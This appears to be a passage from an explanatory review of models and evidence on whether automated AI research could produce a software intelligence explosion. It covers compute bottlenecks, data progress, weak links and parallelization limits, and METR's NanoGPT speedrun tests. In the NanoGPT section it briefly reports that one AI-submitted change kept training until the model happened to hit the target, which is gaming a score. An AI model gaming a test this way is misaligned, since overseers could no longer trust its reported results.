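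Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, and that within this range bottlenecks would not matter much until labor had grown about 100,000-fold. In the table of research effort, they appear to matter sooner. A thousand times the labor raises effort 10-fold at one end of his range and 32-fold at the other. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, on existing hardware, at 10 to 40 percent.

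### Algorithms that need large training runs

Steady algorithmic progress may itself have owed a lot to growth in computing power. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the innovations behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models from 2012 to 2023.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component to measure its contribution. They took a small modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and swapped out components such as its optimizer and its method of encoding word order one at a time, measuring how much more computing the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Combining all the tested innovations, including the switch to transformers from an older type of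 network called an LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separately measured gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so that method can exaggerate progress.

Next they trained both the LSTM and the transformer at several sizes, from 1.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 29 million for the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach a modest level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extending the trend gives a roughly 77-fold advantage at the computing scale of leading models in 2017. At the scale of 2023, even an early version of the transformer would have had a 352-fold advantage.

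| Source of gains, at 2023 scale | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better division of computing between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two rows account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured logarithmically, and both gains depend on the scale of training. (The nearly 7,000-fold total mentioned earlier comes from the paper's first version.) For small training runs, progress over ten years may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain expected from Moore's law over the same period.

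These are extrapolations across several orders of magnitude, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that better-tuned LSTMs might have done better. When they varied the measured difference between the networks' trends by 25 percent, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gains. The study also covers only pretraining, and only up to 2023.

An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues uses an extreme formula to show why this matters for self-improvement:

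C = min(A, T) · T

The numbers in this table are invented. C is capability, T is training compute, and A is the quality of the available algorithms. Better algorithms help only while A is below T. The usual method estimates algorithmic progress as C/T.

| Year | A | T | C | C/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 200 | 40,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 400 | 160,000 | 400 |
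| 4 | 1,000 | 800 | 640,000 | 800 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 800 | 640,000 | 800 |
| 6 | 4,000 | 800 | 640,000 | 800 |

In one six-year scenario, nobody discovers anything for the first four years, yet measured efficiency doubles every year because larger computers make fuller use of an old idea. Compute then stops growing, and researchers double the quality of their algorithms in each of the last two years with no effect on capability. An r estimated from the first four years would be useless for predicting the last two.

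Reality is less extreme, since some innovations help at every scale. But if part of the measured growth in efficiency came from growing compute, the usual estimates of r are too high for a laboratory with fixed hardware. Suppose efficiency at small scale grows 1.5-fold a year, the lowest estimate given earlier, while research effort grows 3.2-fold. Then r is only 0.35, which is surely too low for a laboratory trying to improve small models, because most of the effort went into large ones.

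Cunningham and colleagues give the same reason for caution about the formula, which is that companies may have found algorithms suited to large scale *because* their computers were growing. If compute were fixed, researchers would have strong reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call such a shift in research "directed technical change," and nobody knows how much progress it would allow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* therefore separates what researchers can measure about past innovations from the question of whether future ones could produce a takeoff on constant compute.

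"Fixed" hardware would also be enormous by past standards. If a company with 2023's computers had known only LSTMs, discovering the transformer would have brought a 352-fold gain at once. A comparable idea may exist for today's computers, and AI researchers could find it without new chips. They might have trouble recognizing it, though, because such ideas can look unimpressive in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues even raise the possibility of algorithms that do worse at small scale and better at large scale. The transformer, by contrast, already had a clear advantage in tiny models.

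### Better algorithms or better data

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include every improvement that doesn't come from more computing, so they also count better training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that data account for a large part of this progress. It compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. Their architecture and training setup are almost the same, but Qwen3 is far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure.

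Millidge says this view comes from experience, and he offers little detailed evidence for it. The comparison of two models is also incomplete, because Qwen3 had more data as well as data better suited to the tests.

Ho and colleagues (2024) concluded that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that newer methods get more out of each piece of text. Cunningham and colleagues take this to imply that data will not become a bottleneck. By contrast, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that most innovations in image recognition saved computing rather than data.

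The two views of language models conflict less than they seem to. Ho and colleagues inferred progress from the published results of many models, without controlling for differences in training data. If a new model performs better after training on the same amount of text, the method or the text may be better, and this kind of analysis can hardly distinguish the two. Anson Ho has since written, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), that most software progress might come from better data.

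Millidge proposed a direct test: train old and new recipes on old and new data with the same amount of compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold, and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The newest recipe and newest data together raised it about 15-fold, rather than the 44-fold expected if the gains multiplied, so the two gains overlap.

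This supports Millidge for small models in pretraining, but Patel and Han doubt that the result carries over to leading models. Small models have little capacity and need carefully selected text, while large ones can absorb nearly everything useful. Many recipe improvements also make very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments cannot show. The choice of test matters too. Gundlach and colleagues scored models on how well they predict text and did not compare datasets, because such scores depend on the text used. Benchmark scores make it possible to compare datasets but favor data that resemble the benchmark.

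Even if most progress has come from better data, the implications for self-improvement depend on where the data come from. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were different selections from the same archive of web pages. The gains from better filtering of a fixed archive must eventually run out, and Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering to be a one-time gain. Millidge emphasizes data that experts write by hand, with models learning from the experts' examples and practicing in replicas of real software. Covering every human skill this way would be slow and very expensive, and the need to do so led Millidge to expect human-level AI somewhat later.

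AI can do some of this work. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt observed, in response to Patel and Han, that much past progress on data is the kind that automated researchers could make by training on different selections of data and keeping what works. They could also write practice problems and build simulated environments. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such bottlenecks would slow an intelligence explosion but probably would not stop it from accelerating.

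That seems right for AI research itself, where a computer can often check the result, but less certain for work whose results appear slowly or only in the physical world. Training by trial and error also uses experimental compute, so overcoming a data shortage this way still requires compute that was already scarce.

### Letting revenue buy more computers

All these objections assume that hardware stays fixed. In practice, better AI earns money, which buys chips, data and more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model this process for a whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their model, ideas get harder to find, but two kinds of feedback counteract this. Progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive, for example when better software helps people design better chips. Higher output also pays for more research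 in every field. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is stronger than the rise in difficulty.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the result to AI as a sum of three terms, which has to exceed 1:

software loop + revenue spent on training compute and data + revenue spent on research compute > 1

Suppose the software loop contributes 0.6, so it would fade on its own. If a 1 percent rise in capability increases revenue by 0.3 percent, and a 1 percent increase in both training compute and data raises capability by 1 percent, the middle term is 0.3. If the last term is 0.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. These numbers are invented to illustrate how loops that would each fade alone can sustain one another.

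Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives a simpler version that adds up the values of r for separate loops. It puts the chance that progress would accelerate at about 50 percent for software alone and about 90 percent if AI and robots also design and build the chips. However, the loops can fail together, because both hardware loops get weaker if extra computing stops making AI much smarter.

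In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, the combined feedback leads to a singularity within six years. It assumes that:

- AI has fully automated software research.
- AI has automated 5 percent of the work in other sectors.
- Recent trends in AI progress are a sound basis for the model's parameters.
- Extra output goes into further research.

They add that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, which is a large condition.

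This is a good answer to the claim that limited compute makes explosive growth impossible. It also weakens the objection from scale dependence, because computing power keeps growing in this model as it did when researchers measured the trends. But the critics were attacking a different claim, that of a software intelligence explosion, which needs no new chips. This process requires paying for new chips, building them and supplying them with power, so it could be explosive over several years without being a fast takeoff.

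The economic feedback is also hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled every year, but investors still fund most of their spending, which therefore depends on expectations as well as earnings. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Local opposition can also interrupt the feedback. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the six-year simulation, is also studying the opposite possibility, that the economy will grow too slowly to keep paying for ever larger AI investments.

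## Research tasks AI does not speed up, and easy gains that run out

Revenue can buy more chips, but chips only help with research that AI can do. As long as people still have to do some of the work, their part can limit the overall pace.

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of work and AI learns to do 90 of them. If AI works ten times as fast as people, the project takes 19 hours, so the laboratory finishes projects about five times as fast. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes 10 hours, so the laboratory can never go more than ten times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Speeding the AI up from ten times human speed to instant less than doubles the laboratory's pace, but extending its work from 90 hours to 99 raises the limit from ten times to a hundred times.

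### Weak links

Economists call tasks like those last ten hours weak links. In the model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), every task is essential, so total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task, even if all the others become unlimited. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) gives an example from research. Computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

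The American economy since 1950 fits this pattern. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Yet Jones and Tonetti calculate that American businesses would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving at their old tasks but taken over no new ones. The exact figure deserves little weight, because they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a step they themselves call "heroic."

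They also simulate a future in which automation produces ideas and the ideas allow more automation, so growth speeds up. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy improve like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. We can infer little from these dates about the timing of a software intelligence explosion, because an economy includes building sites and hospitals, while AI research happens almost entirely on computers. Machines may therefore take over its weak links much sooner.

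The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The equation L = C·A from the simplest self-improvement model leaves out the share of tasks and the bottlenecks because it assumes AI does every task.

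### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, puts them back in. It starts from an odd implication of the Jones equation. If research labor is a single quantity, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

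Tadepalli keeps the Jones equation for progress but divides research into many tasks. People can do all of them and AI can do some. A now stands for the general level of AI technology, and the model adds these quantities:

- α is capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. As A rises, the human-only share, 1 − α, shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ).
- ν is efficiency, the amount of work AI gets out of one unit of computing on the tasks it can do. It grows in proportion to A^η.
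- L is the number of human researchers and Z is the computing that runs the AI researchers. Both stay fixed.
- X = νZ is the size of the AI workforce, measured in human researchers.
- σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. (In the compute formula, it measured how easily labor replaces computing.) The model assumes that it is below 1, so the tasks are weak links.

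Doing a task better counts as efficiency here, and only the ability to do a new task counts as capability. If the laboratory assigns people and computing to tasks as well as possible, two limits apply to its research effort R:

R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

The first limit is the size of the whole workforce, and the second is what the laboratory could achieve with unlimited AI workers if people did only the tasks that AI can't. At σ = 0, the second limit is Amdahl's law, and automating 90 percent of tasks allows at most a tenfold increase. At σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the same automation allows up to a 366-fold increase, because abundant work on some tasks partly compensates for scarce work on others. For example, a laboratory that can run any number of experiments has less need to choose them well.

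The table applies the model's full formula for R with σ = 0.61. It shows research effort as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI workforce 10 times the human one | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

If AI can do half the tasks, expanding the AI workforce from 10 to 1,000 times the size of the human workforce raises research effort by only a third. If the AI workforce is ten times the human one, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 percent does not increase research effort, because the same AI workers are spread over more tasks.

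A software intelligence explosion therefore has two conditions:

efficiency returns: λη/β > 1

capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Efficiency returns are the number of times the AI workforce doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which is r applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns are the number of times the second limit doubles. In the long run, the smaller of the two determines whether progress accelerates. If efficiency returns are below 1, the AI workforce grows too slowly to keep up with rising difficulty. If capability returns are below 1, the people doing the remaining tasks hold back overall progress.

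In this model, progress can explode even though α always stays below 1, meaning AI never does all the research. So a critic can't rule out an explosion by pointing to some task that will always need a person. If people always did 10 percent of the research, that would set a fixed limit on progress, but the limit rises as the human share shrinks. The human share approaches zero as the explosion proceeds, so this result is closer to Jones and Tonetti's than it seems.

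### How fast capability and efficiency have grown

Tadepalli estimates both returns by dividing past growth rates by the growth of research staff, the same method used for the earlier estimates of r. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. For efficiency, Tadepalli averages four estimates, with half the weight on the falling cost of running models, and gets growth of about 2.5-fold a year. This gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52.

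The central figure depends a lot on which estimates go into the average and what counts as research effort. One of the four estimates, about 9 percent a year, counts only improvements that help models of every size equally. Leaving out that estimate would raise the central figure to roughly 1.26. Counting experimental compute as part of research effort would lower it to 0.80.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. (Anthropic has rated 378 categories of its own work but released only totals.) Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead and reasons as follows:

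1. AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no task longer than it.
2. Among METR's tasks that take people more than four hours, longer tasks get rarer at a regular rate. On that pattern, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work.
3. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and better software accounts for 46 percent of that growth.

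Together, these figures imply that better software alone would automate a little over two-thirds of the remaining human work each year. The estimate for capability returns is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

The evidence behind step 2 is thin, since only 15 of the 96 tasks take people longer than four hours. If the pattern starts at one hour instead of four, capability returns fall to about 1.4. They fall by a similar amount if σ is 0, and nobody has estimated σ for research tasks. With both changes, capability returns are about 0.5, which would prevent an explosion.

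Step 1 is the bigger problem. Choosing which hypothesis to test may take an expert only a minute, yet an AI that completes day-long programming tasks might still choose badly. METR's tasks have a clear scope and mostly automatic scoring, so the horizon mainly measures how fast well-specified work becomes automatable. If even a few percent of research consists of short judgments that AI keeps getting wrong, the human-only share stops shrinking and the second limit stops rising. The estimate of 3.45 therefore gives little information about the tasks that critics consider the weak links.

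### Why 49 percent is not a probability

Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times and checked both conditions each time.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress explodes | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the first row as a 49 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion. The input ranges were chosen to cover the published estimates, and they describe past AI development, with growth rates from different periods. The model also leaves out experimental compute, which could prevent an explosion, and AI with better research judgment than any human, which could cause one. Because the central estimate is 1.07 and the range is wide, about half of the draws will fall on each side of 1. So the 49 percent mostly shows that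 we can't determine from the data which side is right.

The simulation is more useful for showing which measurement would help most. Efficiency returns are the smaller of the two in 80 percent of draws. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether the model explodes, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. The rest comes from how the inputs combine. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth explode, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth.

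Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to prevent an explosion should therefore slow efficiency gains first. At the central estimate, lowering efficiency returns by about 6 percent would be enough. But with a range of 0.45 to 2.52, nobody could tell whether a given restriction was unnecessary or far too weak.

### Apples within reach

The Jones equation treats past progress as a single number, so it doesn't distinguish between easy improvements used up by people and those used up by machines. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) drop that assumption. They compare AI to a robot that picks apples faster and more cheaply than a person but can't reach the top of the tree. Once it has cleared the lower branches, running it longer yields no more apples.

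In their model, the share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet is

h·e^(−ax − by) + (1 − h)·e^(−by)

Here h is the share of improvements within the AI's reach, x is spending on AI and y is spending on people. The rates a and b measure how quickly each finds improvements per dollar. (Cunningham and Shetty write h as λ, which is unrelated to the duplication penalty.) The first term covers the low apples, which both AI and people can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach.

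Suppose AI can reach 40 percent of the improvements and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as people do, with a = 1 and b = 0.1. The table shows what AI and people would each find alone with the same budget.

| Budget | AI alone finds | People alone find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 38% | 26% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |

At a budget of about 5, AI and human researchers have found the same share of the improvements. Another 5 spent on people would find a further 24 percent of the improvements, while another 5 spent on AI would find less than 1 percent. Someone who compared them only at the first budget might therefore wrongly conclude that AI could replace the researchers. Cunningham and Shetty say that one agent can be as good as one human without two agents being as good as two humans.

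With these numbers, a laboratory should spend the first 1.8 units of its budget on AI and the rest on people. On a budget of 10, it would then find 71 percent of the improvements, compared with 63 percent using people alone. The AI provides a one-time gain, after which people find the same fraction of the remaining improvements per dollar as before. In most self-improvement models, by contrast, better AI permanently raises the rate of progress.

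Each new generation of AI can find improvements that earlier generations couldn't, so the model predicts a series of jumps. In practice the jumps would probably blur together, since companies release new AI systems often and human discoveries create new openings for AI. According to Cunningham and Shetty, the series could accelerate if each doubling of AI's time horizon leads to enough improvement for more than one doubling in the next generation. That depends on how many improvements are just beyond the AI's current abilities, which nobody has measured.

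The evidence they collected up to April 2026 mostly showed real but shallow gains. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on the training code of a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes, and roughly 20 worked, cutting training time by about 11 percent. Karpathy had not found those changes himself, but he did not consider them groundbreaking, and many were adjustments to numerical settings. On a similar problem, two AI contributions gave speedups of about 1 percent each, whereas Muon, a new training method from human researchers, had cut training time by 21 percent and later spread to much larger models.

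Cunningham and Shetty leave out people who work with AI's help, and they treat AI labor as plentiful. Tadepalli's model instead limits the AI workforce but doesn't distinguish shallow improvements from deep ones. The robot's height plays the same role as capability, so in both models adding more copies of an AI can't replace extending what it can do.

### The expenditure horizon

METR (2026) turned the apple-picking idea into a measurement called the expenditure horizon. An AI's expenditure horizon on a problem is the budget at which it and people achieve the same improvement. AI achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Unlike the time horizon, the expenditure horizon includes the cost of running the AI and its experiments.

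METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

METR estimated the cost of people's improvements by interviewing two leading contributors about six of their records and asking a language model to estimate the work behind the others. METR concluded that each 1 percent of speedup took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. At that rate, the whole contest took about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000.

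These figures also bear on β. Early in the contest, when contributors were mostly importing known techniques, a 1 percent speedup cost only about $200. Once few of those techniques were left, the cost was far higher, but it stayed roughly constant while the training time halved from 3 minutes to 1.5. Over that stretch β was close to zero, meaning that the research did not measurably get harder. The contributors said that good ideas were getting scarcer but that their tools and intuition were improving. METR doubts that the cost would stay flat over a wider range. The estimates of working hours are also rough, and they leave out the outside research that inspired some records.

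METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and 32 graphics chips, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds. The two oldest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, which is what one or two human contributions achieve.

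The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70 percent of these two models' ideas good enough to accept, but only 50 to 60 percent of the speedup. One rejected change kept training until the model happened to hit the target. The maintainer called GPT-5.5's faster data loading the "coolest one," but described most of the changes as fiddling with settings, of little use for other models.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

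| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people cost as little as in the first row, AI is more cost-effective only for about the first hundred dollars of spending. Whatever people cost, the speedup from AI remained between 1 and 2 percent after thousands of dollars of spending. That is very little compared with what people had achieved, and METR concludes that AI working alone had so far had minimal effect on progress in NanoGPT.

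The study may understate what AI can do. The starting record already included some AI contributions, so some of the easy gains were gone. METR's setup was wasteful, with experiments making up 70 to 90 percent of the cost in most runs, although METR doubts that a cheaper setup would have raised the final speedup. The Decoder also points out that the study did not cover Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which had already come out. But the study may also overstate what AI can do, because a contest with one precise score suits AI unusually well and some of the models may have trained on it.

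The results are clearer evidence of diminishing returns than of a hard limit. With the newer models, the speedup kept growing by roughly similar amounts each time spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars. The apple-picking model predicts that the gains will eventually stop, but a $10,000 run may be too short to show whether they do.

### Growth spurts

A self-improvement loop that is accelerating today may be using up a small supply of improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways such a growth spurt could end.

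In the first, AI improves only one part of a larger process. If two parts each use computing, total efficiency A depends on the efficiency of both:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose both parts start with the same amount of computing and AI improves only the second. Making the second part 10 times as efficient raises total efficiency 1.8-fold. Making it 100 times as efficient raises the total 1.98-fold, and no further improvement to that part can bring the total to 2. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the algorithms instead of the researchers' work.

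Second, some improvements have a low ceiling. A kernel, the code that carries out a basic calculation on a chip, may already run at 50 percent of the chip's maximum speed, in which case AI can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still have much more room to improve.

AI probably helps most with research where testing an idea takes little compute, such as improving the code that runs finished models. It probably helps less with new model architectures, which researchers may have to test in large training runs. If so, progress could speed up for a while and then stall when the easily tested improvements run out. Someone who measured the feedback loop while progress was speeding up could wrongly conclude that the loop would last.

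### Acceleration in narrow capabilities

Recursive self-improvement requires AI to get better only at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Software efficiency could accelerate even if broad capabilities do not.

An explosion in software efficiency at a laboratory could produce only steady progress in the rest of the world. If efficiency doubled in four months, then in two, then in one, and these doublings raised broad capabilities by 20, 10 and 5 percent respectively, capabilities would improve by about 5 percent a month throughout. This could happen if, for instance, medicine or management required data that better algorithms can't supply.

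Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably extend to mathematics, software and other fields where a computer can check the answer. It might also spread to fields where data are scarce, since an AI that is very good at improving algorithms could discover one that learns from far fewer examples.

A narrow acceleration would weaken forecasts of sudden economic transformation more than worries about safety. Charles Jones observes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging one link can break the whole chain. For example, an AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system.

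### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026) argues from the experience of training language models that AI progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He thinks the usual picture of recursive self-improvement assumes that models can keep improving themselves, that each improvement leads to a bigger one, and that the loop loses no efficiency as it runs. He accepts that AI will become central to AI research and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but he thinks friction will undermine all three assumptions.

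The first friction Lambert describes is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents do well when they have a single number to improve, such as a model's error in predicting text. But a model with a lower error isn't always more useful to people, and the best researchers are good at making many ideas work together. Lambert says more than 90 percent of the difficulty of post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text, is getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse at something else.

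*State of play of AI progress*, an earlier Interconnects essay, gives an example from the training of a model called Tülu 3. Lambert's team found that a small set of instruction-following examples also improved the model's mathematics. An agent optimizing a mathematics score would have had no particular reason to try this, and Lambert calls it a lucky find.

This is a strong argument against treating success on optimization problems as proof that AI can do research in general. The NanoGPT results support it, since most of the accepted changes were narrow even though the problem suited AI well. The argument is weaker as a prediction of how progress will change over time. Lambert says that adding agents to a problem increases loss and repetition. This duplication penalty slows a self-improvement loop but does not by itself stop it from accelerating.

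Readers of Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, raised the main objection. One asked whether the friction is permanent or "just today's bottleneck," and another asked whether much of research could eventually become tasks that are easy to check, which AI already does well. Lambert replied that models get a lot out of existing data but are very bad at creating useful new data. That describes the models of early 2026, and the critics' argument holds only if this weakness lasts.

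So far, the share of research that AI can do has kept growing. METR's time horizons have doubled every few months, and on NanoGPT the models went from no real progress to expenditure horizons in the thousands of dollars within about a year. But both measurements cover tasks with clear goals, which Lambert already expected AI to take over. They provide little evidence about judgment, data creation or combining many ideas. If those also become automatable at a steady pace, the human-only share will keep shrinking, and weak links will delay an acceleration without preventing it. If they don't, faster progress on everything else will bring AI research closer to a limit set by how fast people can do the remaining work.

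## Serial steps, coordination and ceilings

Even if AI took over that remaining work too, and a company could run as many AI researchers as it liked, research would still take time. Some steps have to wait for the results of others, and a huge workforce has to divide up its work and recombine it. Software might also approach a point where little improvement remains possible.

### How much research can happen at once

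Two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, but two research teams that write the same paper add little more to knowledge than one. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues from this difference that extra researchers speed up progress only to the extent that they can work on different parts of a problem at the same time and then combine the results.

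The Jones equation partly allows for this through the duplication penalty λ, but it sets no maximum speed for any λ above zero. Suppose a team of engineers would take a year to double a factory's productivity, and λ is 0.5. The equation implies that a team 2.8 billion times as large would do it in about ten minutes, which Trammell finds implausible. Engineers have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Hiring more engineers can't remove the wait between rounds, but better tools can. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once.

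He calls such tools and methods "parallelization technology" and makes it a separate input to research:

effective research effort = min(R, P)

R is the research effort available, and P is the most that current methods can divide up, coordinate and put back together. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let a single project make use of more AI agents at once. Trammell thinks that in the past P usually grew fast enough for a shortage of researchers to be the tighter limit. Automation could reverse this, because AI researchers can multiply much faster than human ones. He distinguishes three cases:

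1. P improves at least as fast as research effort grows. The standard models then give the right answer.
2. P improves more slowly than research effort, but still fast enough to outrun the advancing frontier. An explosion happens, but more slowly.
3. P improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

A simplified version of the Jones equation illustrates the difference. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, P grows in proportion to A^θ, and P is the tighter limit from the start, then the growth rate is proportional to A^(λθ−β). Progress therefore accelerates only if θ is greater than 1/r. The table assumes that λ = 1 and β = 0.8, so r = 1.25, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a month.

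| θ | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 months | standard explosion |
| 0.9 | 0.93 times as long | 7.5 months | slower explosion |
| 0.8 | equally long | 10 months | steady exponential growth |
| 0.6 | 1.15 times as long | 20 months | growth fades |

An r of 1.25 is compatible with all four outcomes. If P rarely held research back in the past, historical data on effort and results contain almost no information about θ, so a historical r above 1 does not show whether an explosion would follow. An r below 1 still counts against an explosion on fixed inputs, because a limit on parallel work can only reduce effective effort.

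That asymmetry helps the critics because it leaves a gap in the case for an explosion, but it is not evidence that an explosion won't happen. Trammell has no estimate of how fast P improves, although he suggests measuring it with growing groups of AI agents. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion.

### Waiting and coordinating

Part of the wait in AI research comes from the experiments. Training a model means adjusting its parameters in many small steps, each starting from the result of the last. More chips allow more training runs side by side, but shortening a single run requires a technical advance such as faster chips. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses complexity theory to argue that some problems, including physical simulations and some mathematical reasoning, are inherently serial, so the work can't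 be split up efficiently. This argument makes it unlikely that better organization could remove all the waiting, but nobody has measured how much of AI research is inherently serial.

A company also cannot avoid the wait by running every possible experiment at once. Trammell imagines a model with 10 trillion parameters, each a single bit. It has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and storing them all would require a structure so large that light could not cross it within the age of the universe. So researchers have to let early results guide later experiments.

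For this reason, thinking faster is worth more than having more copies. Davidson and Houlden's 900-fold increase in thinking combines 30 times as many researchers with 30 times the speed. With computing power fixed and their median parameters, the extra copies multiply the pace of progress by 2.8 and the extra speed multiplies it by 5.5, which together make progress about 15 times as fast. The duplication penalty applies only to the copies, since a faster thinker finishes a chain of reasoning sooner. However, faster thinking does not shorten the training runs that researchers have to wait for.

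The other part of the problem is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and fit their work together. AI has large advantages here, because a new copy can start with the same weights and context as an experienced one, and copies can exchange code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. He adds that AI researchers presumably won't leave to start rival companies, which some growth models treat as a great benefit, and that each one could become smarter over time.

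Copying also has a drawback, because copies tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Current AI teams are much less diverse than human teams, though he expects fine-tuning to reverse this eventually.

If the jump in coordination is as large as he expects, his argument bears more on how long an acceleration lasts than on how it begins. If automation raised P a thousandfold, research effort could grow nearly that much before P became the tighter limit, and much AI progress might already have happened by then.

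### The length of a cycle

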